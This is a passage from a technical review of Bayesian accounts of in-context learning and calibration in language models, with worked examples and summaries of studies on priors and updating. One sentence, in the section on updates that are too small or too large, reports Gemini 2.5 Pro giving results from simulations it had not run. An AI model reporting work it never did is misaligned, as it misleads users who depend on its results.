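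### Separate candidate tasks can produce a hump

The result changes when the prior favours a few distinct tasks. Suppose the forecaster considers only three possible rates of positive labels: 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6, with prior weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. The true rate is again 0.6, so the forecaster considers the right task but gives it a prior weight of only 1%.

Before any labels, the forecast is 0.495 × 0.9 + 0.495 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.501. It is only 0.10 below the true rate of 0.6, because the two extreme tasks have equal weight and their rates average to 0.5.

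Now suppose that five labels arrive and three are positive. The update goes as follows:

1. The likelihood of a sequence with three positives and two negatives is 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.00729 for the first rate, 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.00081 for the second and 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.03456 for the third.
2. Multiplying by the prior weights gives 0.003609, 0.000401 and 0.000346, which add up to 0.004355.
3. Dividing by that sum gives posterior weights of 0.829, 0.092 and 0.079.
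4. The new forecast is 0.829 × 0.9 + 0.092 × 0.1 + 0.079 × 0.6 = 0.80, which is 0.20 too high.

The same steps with 60% positive labels at each length give:

| Labels seen | Positive | Weight on 0.9 | Weight on 0.1 | Weight on 0.6 | Forecast | Gap from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0.501 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.829 | 0.092 | 0.079 | 0.803 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.682 | 0.008 | 0.310 | 0.800 | 0.20 |
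| 20 | 12 | 0.089 | 0.000 | 0.911 | 0.627 | 0.03 |

Five labels remove most of the probability from the 0.1 task but don't overcome the prior odds of 49.5 to 1 in favour of 0.9 over 0.6. Each block of three positives and two negatives multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.03456 / 0.00729 = 4.7. Two blocks multiply them by only 22, but four multiply them by about 500, well over the 49.5 needed.

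The share of positive labels in real prompts varies by chance instead of being exactly 60%, which makes the gap between confidence and accuracy peak higher and after fewer examples. After one label, the forecaster is 82% confident that the next label will be the same, whichever it was. It is right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, so its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.30. Averaged over all possible label sequences, the gap is 0.10 with no labels, 0.30 after 1, 0.30 after 5, 0.24 after 10 and 0.11 after 20.

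This is prior-data conflict, since a long run of labels that are 60% positive would be surprising under such a prior. Formal checks measure how surprising the data are. A forecaster whose prior gave 0.6 zero probability would settle on 0.9, the closest rate the prior allowed, and stay wrong however many labels it saw.

This hump does not resemble LLaMA-30B's on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews. The first label makes the forecaster overconfident and lowers its accuracy from 60% to 52%, whereas the first example made LLaMA-30B much more accurate and left it underconfident. The overconfidence on Commonsense QA is a closer match, but accuracy rose there too.

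### When confidence lags behind accuracy

A different prior over separate tasks gives a curve much closer to the one on SST-2. Suppose the forecaster gives a weight of 0.1 to the rule that labels match a review's sentiment, 0.1 to the reverse rule, and 0.8 to the possibility that labels are unrelated to the text and are positive half the time. Suppose also that the labels actually always match the sentiment.

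With no examples, the forecaster gives each label a probability of 0.5 for any review. It is right half the time, so its calibration error is zero. Then it sees one correctly labelled review. The sentiment rule's weight stays at 0.1, the reverse rule's drops to zero, and the unrelated-labels task's falls to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.2, 0 and 0.8, so the probability of the right label for the next review is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The forecaster now always picks the right label, but with a confidence of only 0.6.

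| Examples | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Making the right task slightly more probable than the alternatives is enough to make the right label the most probable one every time, but high confidence takes several more examples. The first example therefore raises both accuracy and calibration error, and the error is underconfidence, as it was for LLaMA-30B.

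The data do not conflict with the prior in this example. Under this prior, a correctly labelled review is no more surprising than a wrongly labelled one, and eight correct labels in a row have a probability of 0.10, compared with 0.003 for any particular mixed sequence. The forecaster is also perfectly calibrated over tasks drawn from its prior. After one example, its 60% confidence is right 60% of the time. It looks miscalibrated only because the test uses a single task with unusually clean labels. The prior is invented, so the example is not evidence about what LLaMA computes, but it shows that calibration error can rise and fall without prior-data conflict. The direction of the error and the change in accuracy are more useful for identifying conflict.

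### Task selection and task learning

In both examples, the forecaster can only choose among fixed tasks, so it is doing task selection. With a Beta prior, the forecaster instead adjusts its estimate to fit whatever rate appears in the labels, which is a simple form of task learning. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) combines the two in one model and calls task selection "task retrieval".

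In 2023, Pan and colleagues separated recognising a task from learning it by changing the labels in sentiment prompts. With random labels, a model could recognise the task but couldn't learn a rule from the examples, and its performance did not depend on its size or on the number of examples. With correct labels written as abstract symbols such as 0 and 1, the model had to learn what the symbols meant, and its performance improved with both its size and the number of examples.

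In Lin and Lee's model, each task is a linear rule in which the label y is w·x plus noise. Here w is a list of coefficients, and the inputs x cluster around a point μ. Pretraining tasks come in M groups. Group m makes up a share π_m of all tasks, and its tasks' values of (μ, w) scatter around a centre (μ_m, w_m) with variances σ_μ² and σ_w². The prior over tasks is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped clusters. The noise in inputs and labels has variances σ_x² and σ_y².

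After some examples, the posterior is again a mixture of M clusters, but two things have changed:

- **Re-weighting.** Each group's share changes from π_m to a new value π̃_m, which is higher for groups that fit the inputs and labels in the prompt.
- **Shifting.** Each group's centre moves towards the rule w* that the examples follow.

With one-dimensional inputs and no label noise in the prompt, the shifted centre is

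w̃_m = w* + (w_m − w*) / (1 + δ_w Σᵢ xᵢ²), where δ_w = σ_w² / σ_y²

The model's prediction for a new input x is x × Σ_m π̃_m w̃_m, where π̃_m is the weight of group m and w̃_m is its centre. If the groups are tight (δ_w is small), their centres hardly move at first. A few examples then mainly change the weights, so the model selects a task it already knows. Given enough examples, every centre converges on w*, the prior stops mattering, and the model has learned the rule.

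The shape of a model's prior may also depend on its training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) contrasts a memorising predictor, whose prior covers only the tasks seen in training, with a generalising predictor, whose prior covers the whole distribution those tasks came from. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives how much data each needs and describes a shift from generalising to memorising as training data grow. A memorising predictor can only re-weight separate tasks, so it would be more likely than a generalising one to have a hump.

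### Early ascent

Lin and Lee call it "early ascent" when error first rises and then falls as examples are added. Their simplest case has two equally common groups of tasks. In group 1, inputs lie around +1 and the slope w is −1. In group 2, inputs lie around −1 and the slope is +1. The prompt's inputs lie around +1, as in group 1, but its true slope is +1, as in group 2.

The inputs are therefore evidence for the wrong group and the labels are evidence for the right one. With Lin and Lee's settings (σ_x = 1, σ_y = 2, σ_μ = σ_w = 0.05), the calculation for small k is:

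1. Each input adds 2 on average to the log odds of group 1. The new, unlabelled input counts too, so the total is 2(k + 1).
2. Each label subtracts 1 on average, for a total of k.
3. The log odds of the wrong group are therefore about k + 2, and its weight is about e^(k+2) / (1 + e^(k+2)).

That weight is 0.88 with no examples, 0.95 with one and 0.98 with two. The model becomes more certain of the wrong slope, and its error rises. In the numerical results, selection dominates up to about 32 examples, after which learning begins to reduce the error. The decline is slow because, with δ_w at 0.000625 and an average squared input of 2, the wrong group's slope needs about 800 examples to move halfway to the right one. LLaMA's calibration error on film reviews was back to its starting level by the eighth example, so only much looser groups could explain such a quick recovery.

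The general theorem first identifies the group α that the evidence will eventually favour. This is the group with the lowest value of

‖μ_m − μ*‖² / (2σ_x²) + [((w_m − w*)·μ*)² + dτ_x²‖w_m − w*‖²] / (2σ_y²)

where μ* is the centre of the prompt's inputs, τ_x² is their variance and d is the number of dimensions. The first term measures how badly a group fits the inputs and the second how badly it fits the labels. In the two-group case, group 1 scores 0 + (4 + 4)/8 = 1 and group 2 scores 4/2 + 0 = 2, so the wrong group wins.

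According to the theorem, the expected squared error is higher at some number of examples than at zero if two conditions hold. First, relying entirely on α's rule must give a larger expected squared error than the model has with no examples. Second, the groups must be tight enough, meaning that δ_μ (defined as σ_μ² / σ_x²) and δ_w are both small.

In the proof, the groups are so tight that each is a single point, so there is no shifting. As examples accumulate, re-weighting moves all the weight to α. The error approaches that of α's rule, which by assumption is above the zero-shot error, so the error must exceed the zero-shot error at some finite k. The theorem doesn't give the size of that k. A separate bound shows that the error eventually falls, in proportion to 1 / (δ_w² k²) for large k.

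Lin and Lee assume an optimal predictor. They also trained transformers on data from their model, and these came close to that predictor, though less so with more groups or dimensions. Early ascent also appeared with noisy labels, a non-linear rule and discrete tokens. In the discrete version, each input is one of six numbers, and each task's label is the input plus a fixed step, wrapping around after six. The inputs in the prompt are typical of a rare task with a 4% prior weight, but the labels follow the step of a task with a 48% weight.

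The theorem concerns squared error, not calibration, and its models output a single number with no measure of confidence. For classifiers, squared error can fall while calibration gets worse, as probably happened on SST-2. Early ascent would also imply a loss of accuracy, but the first example made LLaMA-30B more accurate on every task, so early ascent in its current form can't explain those results.

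### GPT-3 and GPT-4 as historical evidence

Lin and Lee cite GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, as an example of early ascent in a real model. Brown and colleagues reported an accuracy of 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the right word, was 3.00, 3.35 and 1.92 respectively. These values correspond to a typical probability for the right word of about 0.33, 0.30 and 0.52.

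But the comparison changes the prompt format as well as the number of examples. In the zero-shot test, GPT-3 continued the passage, while the other tests used a fill-in-the-blank format. Brown and colleagues report that models of every size did worse with one example in this format than in the zero-shot test, and suggest that models need several examples to recognise the pattern. The test also overlapped with GPT-3's training data. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) cites an estimate by the model's developers that 57% of the test passages appeared there, although they judged the effect on the score negligible.

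Lin and Lee gave GPT-3.5 a translation prompt that shows more clearly how a model can select the wrong task. The prompt contained an English question about the colour of an apple with its Korean translation, followed by an English question about the colour of a banana. GPT-3.5 answered the second question in Korean, saying that bananas are yellow, instead of translating it. The input looked like a question to answer, and one example wasn't enough to make the model translate it.

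Lin and Lee also tested GPT-4 on altered addition. Each example combined two numbers from 10 to 99 with an unfamiliar operator, and the result was always their sum plus one. Converted from error rates, the shares of answers that followed each rule were:

| Examples | Ordinary sum | Sum plus one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 50.7% | 39.5% |
| 8 | 20.7% | 75.6% |
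| 16 | 14.9% | 83.2% |

With no examples, GPT-4 often replied that the question was unclear. With one or two, it mostly used ordinary addition, even though the examples contradicted that rule, and by eight it had mostly learned the altered rule. It thus selected a familiar rule before learning the new one, much as the Bayesian model predicts. The error on the altered rule fell at every step, so this isn't early ascent.

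A Bayesian account of this result also has to allow for mistakes in the examples. If labels were always exact, a single example such as 73 + 80 = 154 would rule out ordinary addition. If instead 1% of ordinary sums come out exactly one too high, each altered example multiplies the odds in favour of the new rule by 100, so three of them turn prior odds of a million to one against it into even odds.

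Neither test measured calibration. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and GPT-4 from 2023, and stronger models may well need fewer examples to stop performing a familiar task.

### A distracting format as a rival explanation

Xie and colleagues saw the same kind of dip in their artificial data but explained it differently. When they used 12 concepts and made the transitions between states more predictable, a transformer was less accurate with a few examples than with none, though its accuracy could recover as more were added. They suggest that the "distracting prompt structure" caused the initial loss. Adding the first example to a zero-shot prompt introduces an improbable join between that example and the test input, and the model has only the information in that one example to offset it.

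If the prompt's format causes the dip, a prompt that looks more like pretraining text should reduce it, even with the same examples. If the model is selecting the wrong task, the dip should depend on which inputs the examples contain, and should disappear when those inputs are typical of the right task. The LAMBADA result can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the format changed along with the number of examples.

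Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing the format explanation when they repeated a single example instead of adding new ones. LLaMA's calibration error still rose and then fell. This fits that explanation, because repetition makes the format more familiar but adds no information about the task. However, a forecaster that updated on each copy as if it were an independent example could produce the same curve. A better test would keep the number of examples and the format fixed and vary only how well the inputs match the task.

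## Whether language models update as Bayes' rule requires

The forecasters in the last section followed Bayes' rule exactly. A language model may not, so its forecast can be bad either because its prior doesn't suit the task or because it updates incorrectly on the examples. Prior-data conflict is a good explanation for poor calibration only if the prior is the problem. Researchers have tried to separate the two causes, mostly with coin flips and other artificial data for which they can calculate the right forecast.

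### Forecasts that must not drift

Suppose a forecaster starts from a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats every rate of heads as equally likely, and sees three heads in four tosses. Its forecast of heads is (1 + 3) / (2 + 4) = 2/3. Now it makes up a fifth toss by drawing from its own forecast, and then forecasts the sixth:

1. With probability 2/3 the made-up toss is heads, and the forecast rises to 5/7.
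2. With probability 1/3 it is tails, and the forecast falls to 4/7.
3. The average new forecast is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 14/21 = 2/3, the same as before.

A made-up toss contains no information about the coin, so on average it shouldn't change the forecast. This is called the martingale property. For observed data z₁, …, zₙ and any number of steps k, it requires

p(zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = p(zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ)

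where the left side averages over everything the forecaster might make up in between.

The property follows from exchangeability, which means that the order of the data carries no information. An exchangeable forecaster gives a sequence the same probability in any order, so:

1. Take every sequence that begins with the observed data and has z in position n + 1. Swapping the items in positions n + 1 and n + k turns these into the sequences that begin with the observed data and have z in position n + k.
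2. Swapping doesn't change any sequence's probability, so the two sets have the same total probability.
3. Dividing each total by the probability of the observed data gives the two forecasts, which must therefore be equal.

By de Finetti's theorem, a forecaster that treats an endless sequence of coin tosses as exchangeable makes the same forecasts as someone who has a prior over the rate of heads and updates it by Bayes' rule. A model whose forecasts drift can't be updating this way. But a model whose forecasts don't drift can still have a terrible prior. For example, a forecaster that gives heads a 50% chance forever, whatever it sees, never drifts, and it is equivalent to a Bayesian who is certain that the coin is fair.

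### Short runs and long runs

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied the test to Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They gave each model a list of observations, explained that these were independent draws from one distribution, and had the model continue the list many times over. They used three types of data:

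- **Bernoulli:** sequences of 0s and 1s, with 1s appearing 30%, 50% or 70% of the time.
- **Gaussian:** numbers from a bell curve with a mean of −1, 0 or 1.
- **Clinical text:** patient records in words, in which 70% of patients with a symptom have a disease, as do 30% of those without it.

Falck and colleagues used two statistics to measure drift. One subtracts the average of the second half of each generated run from the average of the first half. The other multiplies each generated value by the difference between two later ones, to check whether a value predicts later change. Both should be close to zero, and the researchers compared them with the 95% range for a Bayesian forecaster put through the same procedure. A third statistic measures how widely estimates of the underlying rate vary from run to run. This spread represents the model's uncertainty about the rate and should shrink as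 the model sees more observations.

With 50 Bernoulli observations, most models stayed within the Bayesian range when they generated 25 more values, although GPT-4 left it at two of the three rates. More models left the range when they generated 100 values. On the Gaussian data, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed even when it generated half as many values as it had observed. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were tested on clinical text, and both deviated.

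Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian, which is right if "Bayesian" means agreeing exactly with Bayes' rule. They point out that small errors add up over long runs. If a model had a 1% chance of going wrong at each value it generated, it would go wrong at least once in 22% of runs of 25 values and 63% of runs of 100. These long-run failures matter less for a few-shot classification prompt, which asks for a single label and never has the model continue from its own output.

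The third statistic showed that GPT-3.5 was overconfident with small samples, because its estimates of the rate varied too little. Even the smallest sample size listed, however, is 20. The overconfidence was also measured on sequences with equal numbers of 0s and 1s on average. On these sequences, a model could be far too sure that the rate is 50% and still give a perfectly calibrated forecast of 50% for the next value.

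In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead found drift at the start of a run. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers left in the prompt. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Much of the drift disappeared when the list of earlier answers began with five that the model had given when asked the question separately.

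Less drift didn't always mean better calibration. With five seeds, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.176 to 0.128 on TinyMMLU, a small exam-style test, but rose from 0.127 to 0.197 on Commonsense QA, where accuracy also rose from 50% to 78%. This rise in both accuracy and calibration error looks just like the few-shot pattern, even though the seeds came from the model and included no labelled examples. The model also scored 78% when asked directly, so the gain in accuracy only undid the harm from the unusual repeated-answer prompt.

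### Coin flips and a bias towards heads

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They measured models' priors by giving them 50 variants of an unfinished sentence such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and rescaling the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" to sum to one. Every model favoured heads. Telling base models how often the coin landed heads made little difference, and they generally still gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%.

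Example flips worked better, with three bringing Llama-3.1-8B's forecasts much closer to the coin's true rate, though even 100 did not make them fully match it. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the error to bad priors and little of it to faulty updating.

A bias towards heads is a clear case of a wrong prior, but it doesn't explain the rise in calibration error. Like the Beta(18, 2) prior in the last section, it causes an error that is generally largest before the first example and then shrinks.

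The same experiments also give reason to doubt that the updating is sound. In one test, the coin landed heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50. Ordinary Bayesian updating reproduced the general shape of the models' forecasts, but a version that gradually forgets old flips fitted better. It keeps a count of heads and a count of tails, multiplies both by a factor γ before each new flip, and then adds one to the matching count. With γ = 1, this is Bayes' rule. The best-fitting values were:

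| Model | Best-fitting γ | Weight of the latest flip |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 12% |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 31% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 53% |
| OLMoE | 0.33 | 67% |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 69% |

After many flips the two counts add up to 1 / (1 − γ), and the latest flip contributes 1 of that total, so its share is 1 − γ, shown in the last column. For half of these models the latest flip outweighs all the earlier ones combined, though Gupta and colleagues call the discount slight. A forecaster that discounts earlier flips never settles on the true rate, however many flips it sees. For a coin that lands heads 25% of the time, its forecasts keep varying with a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1 − γ) / (1 + γ)), which is 0.26 for the instruction-tuned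 Llama and 0.11 for the base version. This may be part of why 100 flips weren't enough.

However, the coin in this test did change. A Bayesian who thought coins could change would also give recent flips more weight, so the forgetting may reflect a reasonable assumption about how the data arise. Forgetting would still be a mistake in a few-shot prompt, where the labelling rule stays the same and the last example should get no extra weight.

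### Bayesian on average over orderings

An exchangeable forecaster gives the same forecast whatever order the examples come in. A language model's forecasts often change with the order, but their average over many orders may still be close to the Bayesian forecast. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) calculate the loss from this dependence on order in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*.

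Suppose the correct Bayesian forecast is 0.7, and a model gives 0.6 with the examples in one order and 0.8 in the other. Its average forecast is exactly right, but every actual prompt is off by 0.1. Chlon and colleagues measure error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(b‖q) = Σ b log₂(b/q), which is the expected cost in bits of using forecast q when b is correct. Here it is 0.031 bits for one order and 0.041 for the other, an average of 0.036, while the averaged forecast has an error of zero. In general,

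average of KL(b‖q_g) over orders g = KL(b‖q̄) + J

where q_g is the forecast for order g and q̄ is the average forecast. The extra cost J is the expected value under b of log₂ q̄ minus the average of log₂ q_g. It is never negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. In the example, all of the error comes from J. A user with a single prompt bears this cost, and can't tell from the forecast whether it is too high or too low.

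The formula doesn't show that the average forecast is Bayesian, so Chlon and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5 models on random sequences of symbols. With four examples and two possible symbols, the 7-billion-weight model's average forecast differed from the Bayesian forecast by 0.011 bits, or about six percentage points when the forecast is near 50%. With four possible symbols, the difference was 0.116 bits after four examples and 0.005 bits after 256.

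The models' forecasts were also suitably cautious after very few examples. Copying the observed frequencies after one example would give every unseen symbol zero probability. The Qwen models' average forecasts gave unseen symbols up to 68% of the probability and were closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the observed frequencies.

Order dependence seems to come from the way transformers represent position. Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers without position information, and these gave the same forecast whatever order the examples were in. In Qwen2.5-7B, restarting the position count at each example cut the variance between orders about 21-fold but made the forecasts slightly worse.

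On ordinary benchmarks, the order of the examples had little effect. With eight examples on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, the probability of the correct answer had a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points across orders. On multiple-choice versions of school mathematics problems, averaging over eight orders reduced expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.320 to 0.310, so order explains little of the miscalibration in that test.

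### Updates that are too small or too large

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used the model's own probabilities as the prior. In one example, a speaker's favourite novelist might be William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. They measured the odds a model gave to the two names before and after adding a sentence saying that the speaker prefers "social observers". Under Bayes' rule, the change in the log odds equals the log of the ratio between the probabilities the model assigns to that sentence given each name. Any mismatch is therefore a fault in updating, even if the model's prior is odd.

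Across 6,460 such cases and base models from five families, the correlation between actual and correct updates was higher in larger models. It was 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.74 for Qwen2.5-14B. But a model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a correlation of 1. The slope of actual against correct updates was below 1 for every model and only 0.48 for Qwen2.5-14B. At that slope, evidence that should turn even odds into a probability of 80% would give only 66%. Qwen2.5-14B also moved in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time.

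Imran and colleagues aren't sure why the updates are too small, but suspect it is related to the evidence sentences being much less probable than the names. If base models also respond too weakly to labelled examples, they would be underconfident after the first one, as LLaMA-30B was on film reviews, even if that example did not conflict with the prior.

Instruction-tuned models can err in the other direction. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, 100 coin flips one at a time, and after each flip compared the model's forecast with the Bayesian forecast from a Beta(1, 1) prior. Smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 50%. Larger models were better at distinguishing coins with different rates of heads, but their forecasts often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. If a coin lands heads 75% of the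 time and a model gives heads a 95% chance, its confidence is 20 percentage points too high.

A prior could produce either error early on. A strong belief that coins are fair would hold forecasts near 50%, and a belief that most coins are heavily weighted would push them toward the extremes. But unless the prior rules out the true rate, both errors should fade well before the hundredth flip. Samanta and colleagues attribute the errors to the size of the updates. They also found that smaller models could give visibly different forecasts when the same flips were given in one prompt instead of over many turns, so some of the error comes from the format.

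Another of their tests measured separately whether models could recognise a pattern and whether they could use it. Models were given a user's film ratings and had to identify which of four types of user the ratings came from, then predict that user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions. A model might likewise identify the right task from its examples and still assign poorly calibrated confidence to its labels.

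*BayesBench* and the coin-flip experiments can't fully rule out an unusual prior. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) avoided this problem in *From Prompts to Posteriors* by stating the prior in the prompt. They invented worlds with eight fictional classes of protein and six experiments, and told the model the prior probability of each class and how to calculate the probability of every result. The model then stated the probability of each class after up to six experiments.

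When they answered without reasoning first, all five models tested were far from the correct probabilities after only a few experiments. Newer models, such as Gemma-4-31B, often picked the most probable class but gave it too much or too little probability. When they reasoned first, the newer models were almost exactly right, apart from arithmetic errors. When the calculation was too hard to do by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it had not run, but it came close to the correct answer once it could run code.

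The results without reasoning are more relevant to few-shot classification, because there the model usually gives a label straight away. But they show only whether a model can do a calculation that the prompt describes. A model could fail at this and still combine labelled examples well, since pretraining may have taught it to do that without explicit arithmetic.

More evidence can also make updating worse. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the correlation measure used by Imran and colleagues to games with hidden information, and reports that models' updates follow Bayes' rule less closely as the interaction goes on. Such a decline would affect long prompts more than short ones.

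### Training models to update by Bayes' rule

If the updating is the problem, training might improve it. In 2026, Qiu and colleagues trained models to recommend flights over five rounds. In each round, the model chose one of three flights for a user and then learned which one the user preferred. They trained one version on the user's actual choices and another on a Bayesian assistant's recommendations, which could be wrong but were always the best guesses from the evidence so far.

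*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the resulting Gemma-2 9B models. The version trained on the assistant's guesses agreed with the assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on the users' true choices. The original model did little better than chance, which is 33%. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either trained model, as exchangeability requires.

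Training on the assistant's guesses also taught the model more about when to be unsure. The correlation between its uncertainty and the assistant's was 0.61, compared with 0.30 for the other trained model. However, both models gave their chosen flight a higher probability than the assistant did. The training data included the assistant's choices but not its probabilities, which may explain why the models learned what to recommend better than how confident to be.

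### Evidence from fewer than ten examples

For prior-data conflict to explain the early rise in calibration error, a wrong prior would have to cause bad forecasts after one to eight examples. The tests differ in how directly they bear on this:

| Study | Fault it locates | Least evidence given | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falck and colleagues | Updating | 20 observations | Drift, and uncertainty about a rate |
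| Kim and colleagues | Updating | No labelled examples, 0 to 5 seed answers | Drift and ECE |
| Gupta and colleagues | Mainly the prior | 0 flips, then 3 | Distance from the true rate |
| Chlon and colleagues | Updating (order) | 1 example | Distance from the Bayesian forecast |
| Imran and colleagues | Updating (too little) | 1 sentence | Change in the odds |
| Samanta and colleagues | Updating (too little or too much) | 1 flip | Distance from the Bayesian forecast |
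| Filbry and colleagues | Updating | 1 experiment | Distance of stated probabilities from the Bayesian ones |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues | Updating, before training | 1 round | Agreement with a Bayesian assistant |

Most of these studies observed probabilities with fewer than ten pieces of evidence, and most found errors in updating in that range. The one study whose main explanation is the prior found an error that shrinks from the first few examples onward. A model's early miscalibration therefore can't be attributed to its prior without first checking how the model updates.

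The coin tests are also much simpler than a film-review prompt. With a coin, the model has to estimate only one unknown rate, but with labelled reviews it must also work out what the labels mean. Its prior over possible tasks could be wrong even if its prior over coins is harmless. Only Kim and colleagues and Chlon and colleagues measured ECE, and neither varied the number of labelled examples, so the cause of LLaMA's early rise is still unknown.

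## What models predict when examples contradict what they have learned

A few-shot prompt can contradict what a model has learned about a task, for instance by labelling positive film reviews as negative. Researchers have created such conflicts to test whether a model follows its examples or its pretraining. These experiments measure how strong the model's prior is and how many examples it takes to overcome that prior. Most record only the model's answers, so they provide little evidence about its confidence.

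### Two formulas that fit the same examples

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, built 25 tasks in which the prior comes from the names of the variables. One task asks how far a beam bends under a load. The deflection y depends on the width w and the depth d of the beam's cross-section:

y = C / (w × d³)

where C is a constant that the prompt doesn't reveal. The task works like this:

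1. The model sees five examples in which width and depth are equal. If the roles of width and depth were exchanged, the formula would be y = C / (w³ × d), which gives exactly the same values for these examples.
2. The model then predicts the deflection of beams with unequal width and depth, where the formulas disagree. By the correct formula, a beam 100 mm wide and 200 mm deep bends a quarter as much as one 200 mm wide and 100 mm deep. By the exchanged formula, it bends four times as much.
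3. Only the names "width" and "depth" indicate which formula applies, so the predictions reveal the model's prior.

The relation score compares the prediction ŷ for a pair of inputs (u, v) with the prediction for the same two values exchanged:

T = log[ŷ(u, v) / ŷ(v, u)] / log[f(u, v) / f(v, u)]

where f is the correct formula. For the two beams above, a model scores +1 if its first prediction is a quarter of its second, −1 if it is four times as large and 0 if the two are equal.

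Ma and colleagues tested five models without extended reasoning: DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The median score was positive on all 25 tasks with the correct names, negative on all 25 with the two names exchanged, and close to zero with neutral descriptions in place of names. Exchanging the names doesn't yet create a conflict, because the examples fit both formulas.

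### The prior weight

To create a conflict, Ma and colleagues kept the correct names and replaced some of the five examples with ones that had unequal inputs and followed the exchanged formula. They did this for 12 of the tasks and compared the results with those for the same examples without names. The median scores over all five models were:

| Contradicting examples | Score with names | Score without names | Prior weight |
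|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.37 | −0.11 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −0.68 | 0.40 |
| 5 | −0.24 | −0.86 | 0.33 |

Without names, the models had almost fully adopted the exchanged formula after five examples. With names, they had moved only a little past the midpoint. The last column applies Ma and colleagues' measure of the prior's influence to these pooled scores:

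prior weight = (T with names − T without names) / (1 − T without names)

The ratio is 0 if the names make no difference and 1 if the model ignores the examples. With five contradicting examples, it is (−0.24 + 0.86) / (1 + 0.86) = 0.33.

Averaged over one to five contradicting examples, the prior weight was 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-5.2, 0.29 for Qwen3.5-397B and 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The weight also varied between tasks, from 0.17 to 1.00, so a model doesn't have a single prior strength that a user could look up. On the soil shear strength task, where the weight was 1.00, the median score stayed at +1 even when all five examples contradicted the names.

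In a longer version with 20 examples, the prior weight fell towards zero as more of the examples contradicted the names. When no examples contradicted them, a strong prior helped, and Gemini 3 Flash's predictions were off by 17%, compared with 46% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Ma and colleagues also tested the models on 20 real datasets, where names and examples agree. Including the variable names raised the median R², the share of variation that the predictions explain, by 0.34 with five examples but by 0.04 with 100. When the researchers attached the names to the wrong columns, the gain with five examples fell to 0.05. The prior therefore affects predictions most when the model has few examples, whether it helps or harms them.

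### Fitting a Bayesian observer

Ma and colleagues compared the models with a Bayesian observer that considers only the two formulas. The observer starts with log odds a in favour of the formula that the names imply, and each contradicting example subtracts b. After k of them, the probability of that formula is

π = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − kb))

and the predicted relation score is 2π − 1. Without names, a is zero and b is unchanged, so the names affect only the prior.

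They fitted a and b to prompts with at most five contradicting examples out of 20, then predicted the prior weights for prompts with 8, 12, 16 and 20 contradicting examples. The correlation between predicted and observed weights was 0.870 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.914 for GPT-5.2, 0.970 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.997 for Qwen3.5-397B, but −0.799 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

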